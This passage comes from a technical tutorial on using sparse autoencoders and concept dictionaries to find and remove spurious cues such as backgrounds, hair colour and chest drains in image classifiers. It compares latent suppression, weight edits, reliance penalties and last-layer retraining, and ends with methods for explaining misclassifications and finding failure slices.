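| Waterbirds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |

Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy by about 14 or 15 points on the two mismatched groups and lowered it by less than 2 points on the others.

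Removing the bird concepts instead serves as a control. If the classifier had improved merely because it used fewer latents, this edit should have helped too. Both edits remove five of the ten latents, but removing the bird concepts does great harm, so it matters which latents are removed. An engineer who tested only on images like the training set could easily miss this harm, because the last column shows that a classifier without any bird concepts still gets 95.0% and 85.8% on the matching backgrounds.

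Sorting by name was not perfect, however. If the five bird concepts responded only to birds, accuracy for each kind of bird should be about the same on both backgrounds. Instead, it was 20 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water, and 10 points lower for landbirds on water than on land. Even if birds are harder to see against trees, that would not explain why landbirds did better on land. Some bird latents may also respond to the background. The "gull" latent, for example, may be more active when there is sea around the gull.

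The other concepts also carry some information about the bird. For instance, "landing" might respond to birds with spread wings. A classifier that used only the background would answer "waterbird" equally often for landbirds and waterbirds on the same background. The classifier without bird concepts got 85.8% of waterbirds on water right, so if it used only the background, it would have got 14.2% of landbirds on water right. It actually got 28.5%. The same calculation predicts 5.0% for waterbirds on land, but it got 28.8%.

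This test was favourable because the classifier had only ten concepts and the researchers could sort them all. In a classifier with thousands of concepts, many others might also encode information about the background.

### Suppressing latents inside CLIP

An engineer can also remove latents from an encoder's inner layers. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this for zero-shot classification in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents for each layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They treated blonde hair as the spurious cue when classifying people in CelebA as men or women, and the background as the spurious cue in Waterbirds.

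They split the training images by whether the cue was present, and selected latent i if

average of fᵢ with the cue > average of fᵢ without the cue + τ

They then set the selected latents to zero, at one layer at a time. A low threshold τ removes many latents and a high one removes few. The researchers tried values from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images and chose among them in two ways. The strict rule looks for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. The relaxed rule gives priority to the worst group and allows accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. These were the best results on the test images:

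| Dataset and rule | Layer | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, nothing removed | – | 92.78% | 77.78% |
| CelebA, strict | 7 | 93.61% | 81.11% |
| CelebA, relaxed | 9 | 94.72% | 86.67% |
| Waterbirds, nothing removed | – | 68.81% | 22.43% |
| Waterbirds, strict | 2 | 68.99% | 24.61% |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 5 | 70.07% | 36.60% |

(The paper's main table pairs the 24.61% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%. Its full results show that the 71.95% belongs to a different autoencoder, whose worst-group accuracy fell to 21.65%.)

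Two controls support the method. Removing random latents changed worst-group accuracy by about one point at most. Applying the same selection rule to CLIP's original neurons gave at most 80.56% on CelebA and no improvement on Waterbirds, so the latents seem to isolate the cues better than single neurons do.

The size of the gains is less certain, because some of the improvement could be luck. All the worst-group figures for CelebA correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 180, so the group probably had 180 images. If so, the strict rule raised the number classified correctly by 6, and the relaxed rule by 16. The layers and autoencoders in the table also seem to be the ones that did best on the test images, out of 58 combinations for CelebA.

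The selection rule also has a weakness, because it doesn't hold the class fixed. In the Waterbirds training set, as calculated earlier, a latent that responds only to webbed feet would be more active on water by 0.83 on average. The rule would select this latent at any threshold below 0.83, and removing it would make waterbirds harder to recognize. This may partly explain why, under the strict rule, no autoencoder improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at seven of the twelve layers.

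The rule as printed also selects latents for only one side of the cue, which for Waterbirds is water. A "bamboo" latent would therefore stay on, and the waterbird in bamboo would still score −0.9. Running the selection again with the two sets of images swapped would find the land latents. Joseph and colleagues may have done this, since they describe their selected latents as showing land and water backgrounds.

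They also used the method against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. Writing "tiger" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. The researchers compared ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies that differed only in the added text, which avoids the problem with the class.

They selected latents in the last layer with a threshold of 1, then added every latent whose dictionary vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This gave 495 latents, about 1% of the dictionary. Removing them raised accuracy on three collections of attacked images from 54% to 79%, from 66% to 72% and from 63% to 67%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points. A defence designed for these attacks, which adds a learned token before the class name, reached 83%, 73% and 66%, so removing latents did about as well on the last two collections.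 Combining both defences gave 88%, 73% and 67%.

### Removing concepts from other dictionaries

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, switch concepts off using a statistical method with only 50 concepts instead of a sparse autoencoder. They find the 50 perpendicular directions that capture most of the variation in a dataset's CLIP embeddings. They then rotate these directions together so that each image has large coefficients for a few of them and small ones for the rest. This rotation, called Varimax, makes the concepts easier to interpret.

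To find the spurious concepts in Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that combine types of bird with types of background, and checked which descriptions best matched each concept. If a concept's top descriptions shared a background but named different birds, they treated the concept as spurious. They set its coefficient to zero, rebuilt the embedding from the remaining concepts, and used the new embedding for zero-shot classification.

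They did the same for iWildCam, a collection of pictures from wildlife cameras in which the camera's location is the cue, and for hair colour in CelebA, with glasses as the cue. They also measured the effect of rebuilding the embedding without removing anything:

| Measure | Original embedding | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
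| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing because, as the middle column shows, rebuilding the embedding accounts for only 0.9 of the 22.6 points gained on the worst group. The rest comes from removing the background concepts.

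The evidence from the other two datasets is much weaker. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 0.9 points, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy widened from 7.0 to 7.5 points. On iWildCam, accuracy tripled, but recall averaged over the 182 classes was only 0.6%, barely above the 0.55% (1/182) that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Accuracy may have risen simply because the classifier chose a common class more often.

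Choosing concepts is even simpler with SpLiCE, because its dictionary consists of words. In the CelebA test, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, and a linear probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 59%. As intended, the edit affected gender classification much less. Zero-shot accuracy barely changed, and the gender probe's accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

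Bhalla and colleagues decompose the image before setting the unwanted weights to zero, and this order matters. If an engineer instead deleted "glasses" from the dictionary and decomposed the image again, a related word such as "sunglasses" could get a larger weight and restore much of the cue.

### Zero or the average

Instead of setting a latent to zero, an engineer can set it to its average activation over the training images. In a linear bottleneck, this makes little difference. Let S be the set of latents to remove and μᵢ the average activation of latent i. Setting them to zero gives the score

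Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x), summed over the latents not in S

and setting them to their averages adds

Σ wᵢ μᵢ, summed over the latents in S

The second sum is the same for every image, so it moves the boundary between the classes but doesn't change which images score higher than others.

Moving the boundary can still change many answers. Suppose a quarter of the training images for the bird classifier show water and three-quarters show bamboo, always with an activation of 2.0. The average activations are 0.5 for water and 1.5 for bamboo, which add 0.5 × 2.0 − 1.5 × 1.2 = −0.8 to every score. A waterbird then scores 0.7 and a landbird −0.8, so the classifier gets both right. If half the images showed each background, the averages would add 2.0 − 1.2 = +0.8, and the classifier would call every bird a waterbird. It is safer to remove the latents and then choose the constant again, using images in which the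 birds appear on both backgrounds.

The choice between setting a latent to zero and setting it to its average matters more inside an encoder, where the later layers are not linear. If a latent is active in almost every image, setting it to zero can produce activations unlike any that the later layers received in training. Using the average would keep them closer to normal. For a rare latent, the two options are nearly the same, since a latent with an activation of 2.0 in 1% of images and zero in the rest has an average of only 0.02. Joseph and colleagues used zero, as did Zhao and colleagues, so their results don't show whether averages would have done better.

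### Correcting the original activation or using the reconstruction

Outside a concept bottleneck, the engineer can either replace the original activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, leaving out the unwanted latents, or, as Li did, subtract those latents' contributions from the original activation.

Reconstruction can lower accuracy even before anything is removed, and subtraction avoids this loss. Zhao and colleagues' middle column shows that reconstruction alone lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 3.1 points and accuracy on iWildCam by more than a third.

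Joseph and colleagues don't say which option they chose, but their controls suggest they corrected the original activation. Removing random latents usually left the accuracy figures exactly the same, which would be unlikely if the later layers had received an imperfect reconstruction.

Subtraction may leave some of the cue behind, though. In the earlier three-neuron example, the sparsity penalty shrank the "water" activation from 3 to 2.8. The original activation was (3, 0.2, −2), so subtracting the latent's contribution gives (0.2, 0.2, −2), which still contains a little water. The reconstruction without the latent is (0, 0, −1.8), which contains none. An engineer who wants to remove a strong cue can measure how much this remainder affects the scores and subtract slightly more if necessary.

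### One layer or several

Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse cues such as backgrounds are easiest to remove in early layers, before the encoder mixes them with other information, and that localised cues such as blonde hair are easier to remove later. The best layers in their table fit this, but two datasets are weak evidence. On Waterbirds under the relaxed rule, the best layer was 5, 1 or 6, depending on the autoencoder.

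The autoencoder trained on Waterbirds also did worse than the best one trained on ImageNet, with a worst-group accuracy of 30.22% compared with 36.60%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which may be too few to learn a good dictionary, even with the altered copies the researchers added.

A cue removed at an early layer can return at a later one. If an engineer switches off the "water" latents at layer 5, layer 6 may still detect the lake from boats, reflections and whatever else remains in the patch tokens. Removing the cue at several layers could prevent this, but each layer would need its own dictionary, selection of latents and threshold. With ten possible thresholds per layer, three layers give 1,000 combinations, and the one that performs best on a small validation set could easily do so by chance. Joseph and colleagues tested only one layer at a time.

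### Why some of the cue remains

Even on Waterbirds, where removal worked best, none of these methods eliminated the background's effect on classification. After Zhao and colleagues removed the background concepts, worst-group accuracy was still 28.9 points below average accuracy.

The same latent can carry evidence about both the bird and the background. Suppose a "gull" latent has a weight of 2.0, and its activation on gulls is 1.0 at sea and 0.7 on land. It then adds 2.0 points at sea and 1.4 on land. The 0.6 difference comes from the background, but removing the latent would also remove all its evidence that the bird is a gull. An engineer would probably keep this latent and accept the remaining bias. A latent that adds 2.0 points at sea and 0.2 on land is a much better candidate for removal.

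The cue can also reach the classifier through latents that the engineer didn't select. For a bottleneck, the earlier measure of how much the cue changes the average score works here too. With Δᵢ as the difference the cue makes to latent i's average activation within a class, the effect that remains after removing the set S is

Σ wᵢ Δᵢ, summed over the latents not in S

If water raises the score by 3.0 points through the "water" latent, 0.6 through "boat" and 0.4 through "reeds", switching off "water" still leaves 1.0 point. Joseph and colleagues also switch off latents with similar dictionary vectors, which helps when several latents represent nearly the same thing, such as printed text in different places. This would probably miss "boat", which tends to appear with water but has little reason to have a similar vector.

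Using perpendicular concepts, as Zhao and colleagues do, doesn't solve this problem. Setting a concept to zero removes everything along its direction, but the coefficients of the other concepts can still vary with the background, because concepts with perpendicular directions, as "boat" and "water" could have, can still appear in the same photographs.

An engineer can look for leftover information by training a new linear classifier to predict the background from the remaining activations. Even if the original classifier doesn't use this information, a retrained one could.

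### The labels that each method needs

Methods that switch latents off differ in how much they need to know about the cue:

| Experiment | How the researchers chose what to remove | Cue labels on images |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Sorted ten concept names by hand | None |
| Joseph and colleagues | Compared activations with and without the cue | Training and validation images |
| Zhao and colleagues | Compared concepts with text descriptions | None |
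| Bhalla and colleagues | Looked up words for glasses | None |

Someone still had to know in each case that the background, the hair or the glasses were the problem. It isn't fair to compare an ordinary classifier, trained without cue labels, with a method that uses them to select latents and again to set the threshold. The method should be compared with a classifier trained on equal numbers of images from every group, which an engineer could build with the same labels. Joseph and colleagues' comparison with CLIP's neurons is fair in this respect, because they chose the neurons with the same labels.

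Baselines differ between papers, as they do with ordinary training. Joseph and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14 points to 36.60%, which is still below the 38.1% that Zhao and colleagues started from with an unedited CLIP model of the same size.

It makes sense for an engineer with only a few labelled images to divide them into three sets, one for selecting latents, one for choosing the threshold, layer and dictionary, and one for measuring the result. Each set needs some images from the rare groups, which can be difficult to find. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has 56 waterbirds on land. A third of that is about 19 birds, so a single bird would change the group's accuracy by about 5 points.

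## Changing the weights so that the correction lasts

An engineer who corrects a classifier by switching latents off has to repeat the correction for every image. In an ordinary classifier, this takes extra computation, because the program has to run the dictionary to find how active the unwanted latents are before it can subtract them. Anyone who copies the classifier without the dictionary gets the uncorrected version. A regulator may also prefer to test one fixed set of weights.

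Setting a latent's class weights to zero in a concept bottleneck is a permanent correction, but the dictionary remains part of the classifier. The methods below correct ordinary classifiers, and any that use a dictionary need it only while the engineer is making the correction.

### Turning a latent into a weight edit

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses a dictionary to edit a classifier's final layer. The dictionary comes from a small autoencoder trained on this layer's input activations, which are 512 numbers for a ResNet-18 and the class token for a ViT-B/16. The autoencoder has no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. To find the latent that matters most for a class, Flovik averages each latent's activation over that class's images and picks the latent whose average is furthest from zero.

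The edit then multiplies each final-layer weight w_cj, which connects neuron j to class c, by a factor:

w′_cj = w_cj · max(0, 1 − α|d_j|)

Here d_j is the j-th number in the latent's dictionary vector, and α is the strength of the edit. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the latent's influence instead.

Suppose a classifier has three neurons, its weights for "waterbird" are (1.0, 0.5, 0.5), and the "water" latent has the dictionary vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). With α at 1, the weights become (0.2, 0.2, 0.5). One unit of the water latent used to add 1.1 to the waterbird score and now adds 0.28.

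The formula uses the absolute value of d_j, so it weakens the neurons that the latent uses, and this also affects other concepts that use them. If "bamboo" has the vector (−0.6, 0.8, 0), which is perpendicular to "water", one unit of it used to change the score by −0.2. After the edit, it changes the score by +0.04. An alternative is to subtract the direction itself from the weights:

w′ = w − (w · d)d

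This gives (0.12, −0.16, 0.5). Water now adds nothing, and bamboo still changes the score by −0.2. Flovik doesn't test this alternative.

Flovik also defines a critical strength for each image, which is the smallest α that brings the score of the correct class, leaving out its constant, to zero. A low value means that the class depends heavily on one latent. For small edits, the critical strength is approximately

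α_crit ≈ Σ w_j x_j / Σ |d_j| w_j x_j

where x is the image's activation. An image with x = (2, 1, 3) has a waterbird score of 4.0, and the estimate is 4.0/1.9, or about 2.1. In fact, no α is large enough. The first two weights reach zero and stay there, while the third neuron, which the edit never touches, still contributes 1.5. The estimate is therefore only a lower bound. It was reasonable for most ResNet-18 images but poor for most ViT images.

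### The effect on other classes

Flovik tested the edits mainly on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Suppressing the main "church" latent reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero in both networks but hardly affected the other nine classes. Ten autoencoders trained from different seeds learned different latents, but suppressing each one's main church latent had almost the same effect.

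The edits were less precise on CIFAR-100, where Flovik tested only the ResNet-18 and more of the latents responded to several classes, such as babies, boys and girls. Suppressing the main latent for aquarium fish had limited effects on other classes at moderate strengths and larger ones at high strengths. Flovik could suppress every Imagenette class when the network was fine-tuned with batches of 8 to 16 images, but with batches of 64 to 128, some classes remained partly recognisable even after strong edits.

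These experiments show that the edit can make a classifier fail on a chosen class, which is different from making it stop using a spurious cue. The closest test of the latter involved a "tower" latent that responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left churches largely unaffected and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. This is good evidence that the classifier used towers to recognise petrol pumps. Flovik didn't use Waterbirds or any similar dataset, so we don't know whether SALVE improves worst-group accuracy.

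Two simpler interventions suppressed classes about as well as SALVE. One edits the final layer using a single example image, and the other adds a multiple of the dictionary vector to the activation while the classifier runs. SALVE's advantages over the second are that its edit is permanent and adds no computation at run time.

### Penalising reliance during training

With SALVE, the engineer has to decide which latents to weaken or strengthen, and by how much. Fel and colleagues instead train the classifier with a penalty on its use of the cue. They minimise

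task loss + λ · average of ν(z, v)²

where z is the activation at some layer, v is the direction of the cue, with length 1, and ν measures how much the class score s depends on that direction. They compare several versions of ν, including these:

| Penalty | ν(z, v) |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z) · v |
| Gradient × Input | (∇s(z) · v)(z · v) |
| Shuffle | Change in s when z gets another image's value along v |

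For a linear classifier with weights w, the gradient ∇s(z) is w, so the first penalty becomes λ(w · v)². As long as images differ along v, all three penalties are zero exactly when w is perpendicular to v.

The advantage over switching a latent off is that the other weights can adjust. Suppose every training waterbird has an activation of 1.0 for webbed feet and 2.0 for water, and the classifier needs a score of 4. Weights of 0.8 and 1.6 produce that score, as do weights of 4 and 0. Both pairs fit the labels equally well, but the penalty favours the second. On a waterbird in a forest, the second pair gives a score of 4, while the first pair with water switched off gives only 0.8.

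Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on their own version of Waterbirds, in which all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background. To find v, they placed each of 64 birds on both land and water and averaged the difference between the two embeddings. This doesn't require knowing which birds are waterbirds.

When a small DINOv2 encoder was trained together with its classifier, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Adding the penalties on the final embedding gave 93% to 97.7%, and adding them at an earlier layer, block 9, gave 85.9% to 93.8%. When the encoder was frozen, the penalties came close to the accuracy of training on balanced data, but so did simpler methods such as removing v from the embedding.

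The choice of direction matters more than the choice of penalty when the encoder is frozen. In one comparison, the average difference gave about 90%, while the weights of a linear probe trained to detect the background gave about 80%. These two directions reflect the earlier distinction between describing how a concept changes the activation and detecting the concept. This suggests using a latent's dictionary vector for v rather than its row of encoder weights. But Fel and colleagues didn't use a sparse autoencoder for these Waterbirds results, so the results support the penalty but provide little evidence about dictionaries.

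They did use one to make the penalty conditional. They trained a classifier to recognise English springer spaniels by the tongue when it is visible and by the ears otherwise. Latents determined both when each rule applied and which directions to penalise. Heat maps and masking experiments indicated that the classifier followed the rule. A conditional penalty could be useful when a cue is legitimate evidence in only some images.

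### No longer using a cue and no longer encoding it

When the encoder is trainable, training can satisfy a penalty either by making the classifier stop using the background while the encoder still represents it, or by making the encoder stop representing the background.

The Gradient penalty had the first effect. Embeddings of the same kind of bird on land and on water remained separate, and a linear detector could still identify the background almost perfectly. With Gradient × Input on the final embedding, the two sets of embeddings merged, and even a newly trained nonlinear detector could not identify the background. This happened because Gradient × Input contains the factor z · v, and training can reduce the penalty by changing the encoder until that factor is close to zero.

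Either result may be fine for someone who only wants to classify birds, and the penalties on the final embedding that gave the highest accuracy removed the background. But an encoder that no longer represents water is less useful for other tasks, such as describing habitats. An engineer who wants to check later whether errors depend on the background would also prefer that the background stay readable. Freezing the encoder guarantees this, since only the classifier can change.

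Training the encoder can also move its representation of the background to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. Fel and colleagues therefore recompute v from the paired images every 100 training steps. An engineer who takes v from a dictionary has the same problem, because the dictionary describes the encoder as it was before training.

### The chest x-ray result

The chest x-ray experiment does use a dictionary to choose the directions. As described earlier, a language model picked out latents for chest drains and other suspicious cues, and Fel and colleagues built eight directions from the images that activated those latents. They then trained a linear classifier on frozen embeddings with a penalty on those directions, and the finished classifier runs without the dictionary.

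On the worst group, ordinary training scored 33.3% and balanced training scored 56.0%. The penalties and the methods that erase a direction all closed most of that gap when they used a single direction computed from drain labels. Several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions from the dictionary.

This is the best evidence so far that a dictionary can help make a lasting correction, but the test groups were so small that one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. Fel and colleagues also used a validation set of the same size to choose the number of directions. The target of 56.0% was low, since flipping a coin would get about 50% of each group right. The correction removed much of the harm done by the drains but did not produce a classifier that a doctor could use.

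### Retraining the last layer

The standard simple correction, from 2022, doesn't use concepts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary networks encode the bird well but give the background too much weight, so they kept the encoder and replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.

For Waterbirds, this set had only about 500 images, while the ResNet-50's embedding has 2,048 numbers, so the new layer could easily fit accidental patterns. To reduce this risk, the researchers used an L1 penalty, trained the layer on ten random balanced subsets, and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Without the L1 penalty, it rose to 87.7%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, partly because the background helps classify images like those in the training set.

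They got a similar result for hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, and average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

The method also works when the encoder was never trained on mismatched backgrounds. Retraining the last layer on balanced subsets with at most 56 images per group then raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 31.9% to 89.9%. But the method depends on a good encoder. Without pretraining on ImageNet, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%.

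Once the embeddings are stored, training a new last layer on 1.2 million images takes minutes on a single GPU. The main work is labelling images for both class and cue, and finding enough of them in the rare groups.

### Editing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, change even less, only one weight per class. They copy the classifier and train the copy's last layer to recognise the cue, such as land or water. They then score every connection in that layer by its activations and gradients, favouring connections that are active mainly for one class. They use the best-scoring connection to choose which weight to edit in the original classifier.

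If w is the weight to edit and ‖w_c‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights for that class, the full edit replaces w with

f(w) = −(‖w_c‖² − w² + 1) / w

This makes the new decision boundary perpendicular to the old one. For weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), editing the first gives −1.2/0.5 = −2.4. Such a large change can do a lot of damage, so the researchers use only a fraction r of it:

w′ = r f(w) + (1 − r)w

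With r at 0.13, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.12.

The formula doesn't contain the direction of water in the embedding, so the result depends on finding the right connection and a suitable r. A connection may also serve several concepts. Hakemi and colleagues tested a classifier that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. For most digits, they could make it fail on that digit without much harm to the rest. They couldn't fully remove the digit 3, probably because it shares its features with 8.

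On Waterbirds, the edit raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2%. It also raised a ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 89.3% to 93.6%, while the ViT's average accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

Hakemi and colleagues' method relies on more labels than they suggest when they say it needs no group annotations. They trained the Waterbirds copy on 16,788 images labelled for background, and the CelebA copy on 202,599 images labelled for gender. They also chose r based on the accuracy for each group, which requires some images labelled for both class and cue.

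### Comparing the corrections

The table gives the Waterbirds results where they exist:

| Correction | Labels for the cue | Computation | Worst-group accuracy | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALVE | None, but someone has to choose the latent | Small autoencoder, then one rescaling | Not measured | Few on Imagenette, more on CIFAR-100 |
| Penalty on reliance | 64 birds, each on both backgrounds | Training encoder and classifier | 51.6% to 93–97.7% | Some versions erase the background from the encoder |
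| Last-layer retraining | About 500 images, also labelled for the bird | Logistic regression | 74.9% to 92.9% | Average accuracy falls by 3.9 points |
| Single-weight editing | 16,788 images, plus group labels to choose r | Training one layer of a copy | 75.3% to 93.2% | Average accuracy falls by 4.6 points |

Last-layer retraining and single-weight editing are the easiest to compare, because both were tested on a ResNet-50 with nearly the same starting accuracy. Their Waterbirds results are too close to show which is better. Retraining scored higher on CelebA (88.3% compared with 84.9%), while editing scored higher on a set of cats and dogs with unfamiliar backgrounds (78.3% compared with 72.8%). An engineer who already has a few hundred balanced images has little reason to prefer the single-weight edit.

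The penalty's higher figures don't show that it is better than retraining, because Fel and colleagues used a different encoder and built their own version of the dataset, with no mismatched backgrounds in training. The closest result for retraining is the 89.9% from an encoder that had also never seen a mismatched background, but that encoder was a ResNet-50. A fair test would use the same 64 paired birds for both methods. Retraining the last layer on their 128 images would only require labeling each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, provided there are enough of both kinds.

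The x-ray experiment comes closest to a direct comparison between a dictionary method and last-layer retraining. The encoder was frozen and the classifier was linear, so training the classifier on balanced data amounts to retraining the last layer. The penalty with dictionary directions did at least as well as this retraining in several settings, though the groups were small. It didn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the 600 x-rays used to find the directions were already labeled for disease and drain and could have been used to retrain the last layer directly.

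SALVE has no comparable result. Someone could test whether it helps against spurious cues by suppressing the background latents of a Waterbirds classifier and measuring accuracy on all four groups. The test should compare this edit with subtracting the latents' directions from the weights, which takes just as little compute, and with retraining the last layer using whatever labels the engineer used to choose the latents.

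Until such tests exist, last-layer retraining is the sensible first choice for a known cue. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows the cue, since an engineer who doesn't suspect that the classifier relies on drains won't know to collect a balanced set of x-rays with and without them.

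## Explaining misclassifications and finding groups of images that fail

The corrections described so far start from a cue that someone suspects. An engineer can also start from the classifier's mistakes, by tracing one wrong answer to the latents that contributed to it or by looking for latents that recur across wrong answers.

### Tracing one wrong answer

Suppose a concept bottleneck predicts class p for an image whose correct class is y. Each class score is a sum of latent contributions, so the predicted class leads the correct one by

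s_p(x) − s_y(x) = Σᵢ (w_pi − w_yi) fᵢ(x)

Each term shows how far latent i pushed the decision towards the wrong class. In this invented example, a classifier has mistaken a heron for a crane:

| Latent | Activation | Weight for crane | Weight for heron | Push towards crane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long legs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| red crown | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | +2.0 |
| curved neck | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
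| grassland | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.6 |

"Long legs" and "red crown" each add 2.0 points to the crane score. But "long legs" adds just as much to the heron score, so it doesn't help explain the mistake.

The crane's score is 1.6 points higher than the heron's. Switching off "red crown" puts the heron ahead by 0.4, while switching off "grassland" leaves the crane ahead by 1.0. In a classifier with many classes, the engineer should also check that no third class now has the highest score.

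Switching latents off tests only the ones that were active, but the error could equally come from a latent that should have been more active. If "curved neck" usually has an activation of 1.5 on herons in this pose, raising it to that value also puts the heron ahead by 0.4. Both changes correct the answer, so the engineer has to look at the photograph to choose between them.

The same calculation works for an ordinary linear classifier once the engineer projects its weights onto the dictionary. In some images, though, the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct may have caused the error.

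### Three causes of an error

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A concept was not detected | The heron's neck is clearly curved, but "curved neck" is barely active | A better dictionary or encoder |
| A concept was detected where it is absent | A red leaf behind the head activates "red crown" | Removing or replacing the latent |
| A concept was detected correctly but weighted wrongly | The heron really is in grassland, which counts too strongly for cranes | Retraining the linear layer with more herons in grassland |

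Spurious backgrounds usually belong in the last row. If the dictionary misses a concept, a linear probe on the original embedding can help locate the problem. If the probe detects the curved neck, the information was in the embedding and the dictionary failed to capture it. If the probe also misses it, a new dictionary for the same embedding probably won't help.

Whether an error counts as a false detection or a wrong weighting depends on the latent's name. If a latent named "red crown" actually responds to any small red patch, it correctly detected a red patch, and the classifier's mistake was to treat red patches as strong evidence for cranes. The engineer should therefore test the name before deciding on the cause. The engineer should also check the image's label, since the bird may really be a crane.

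### Sparse linear layers before sparse autoencoders

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, 2021) explained errors in much the same way without a sparse autoencoder. They froze a trained network and replaced its last layer with a sparse one, so their features were ordinary neurons. A ResNet-50's last layer normally uses 2,048 features for every ImageNet class. The sparse layer used only about 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

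Short explanations also described the sparse layer better than the ordinary one. With only the ten largest-weight features for each class, the sparse layer still reached 69.8%, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary layer.

Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse classifier's errors, which shows that many errors depend on one feature. It doesn't show that the feature was at fault, because removing the strongest evidence for a prediction would also change some correct predictions.

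Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could see why the feature had been active. They showed annotators misclassified images together with two synthetic pictures, each showing a pattern that strongly activates a feature. One picture was for the top feature of the wrong class and the other for the top feature of the correct class. The annotators, who didn't know either class, judged the wrong class's feature to be present in 70.7% of the images and to be the better match of the two in 60.1%. When the researchers substituted a random feature, these figures fell to 16.6% and 10.6%.

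In about 70% of these cases, the feature was probably responding to something in the picture, so the error more likely came from the weight the classifier gave the feature than from a false detection. For one error involving a feature for red tips, Wong and colleagues suggest adding training pictures of maracas without red tips. The other cases are harder to interpret, because the feature may have misfired or the synthetic picture may have been hard to read. The annotators compared pictures with other pictures, so the test doesn't show whether a verbal name would have fit the feature.

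### Errors in vision-language models

Vision-language models such as LLaVA also contain image encoders. No simple formula gives a latent's contribution to one of LLaVA's answers, because the encoder's output passes through a language model first. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on PatchSAE by building an interactive tool for these models. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-Next-8B. For each word of the answer, the tool ranks the latents by their activations in the patches that the language model attends to. Users can then change latents and run the model again.

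The researchers describe three errors:

- In a picture of a cup held in a gloved hand, LLaVA answered that the cup was on a surface, although latents for gloves were active. It answered correctly when the question mentioned a mitten. The encoder had detected the cue, but the language model hadn't used it.
- In a picture of an elderly person with a walking frame, latents for wheelchairs and sitting were active, and LLaVA answered that the person was sitting. Removing those latents changed the answer to "standing".
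- LLaVA described an optical illusion as a duck, although rabbit latents were also active. Suppressing the duck latents and strengthening the rabbit ones changed the description to a rabbit.

The tool groups latents with similar activations across the words of the answer, so users can remove all the latents for a concept together. The three examples show how such an investigation works, but they were selected, so we can't estimate from them how often it would find the right explanation.

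### Finding latents that are common among errors

A single error may be an accident, so an engineer also wants to find failure slices, which are describable groups of images that the classifier gets wrong unusually often. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which concerns medical images, defines an error attribute as one where, among images of the same class, the error rate is much higher for those with the attribute than for those without it.

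Keeping the class fixed matters because some classes are harder than others. If a classifier often misclassifies herons, every latent that responds to herons will be more common among its errors, including latents that help it classify them correctly.

A simple search takes images that weren't in the training set and splits them in half. In the first half, the engineer counts how often each latent is active among the errors and the correct predictions of one class. Suppose there are 1,000 images of herons, and the classifier gets 200 wrong. The counts for two latents, again invented, are:

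| Latent | Active among 200 errors | Active among 800 correct predictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| reeds | 50 (25%) | 80 (10%) | 0.00000002 |
| overcast sky | 40 (20%) | 100 (12.5%) | 0.006 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the latent had no connection with the errors. For "overcast sky", a p-value of 0.006 would be convincing if the engineer had tested only that latent. But in a dictionary of 10,000 latents unrelated to the errors, about 60 would have a p-value this low by chance.

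The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of latents, which gives 0.000005. "Reeds" meets this threshold, but "overcast sky" doesn't. The classifier misclassifies 38% of the images that activate "reeds" (50 of 130) and 17% of the others (150 of 870).

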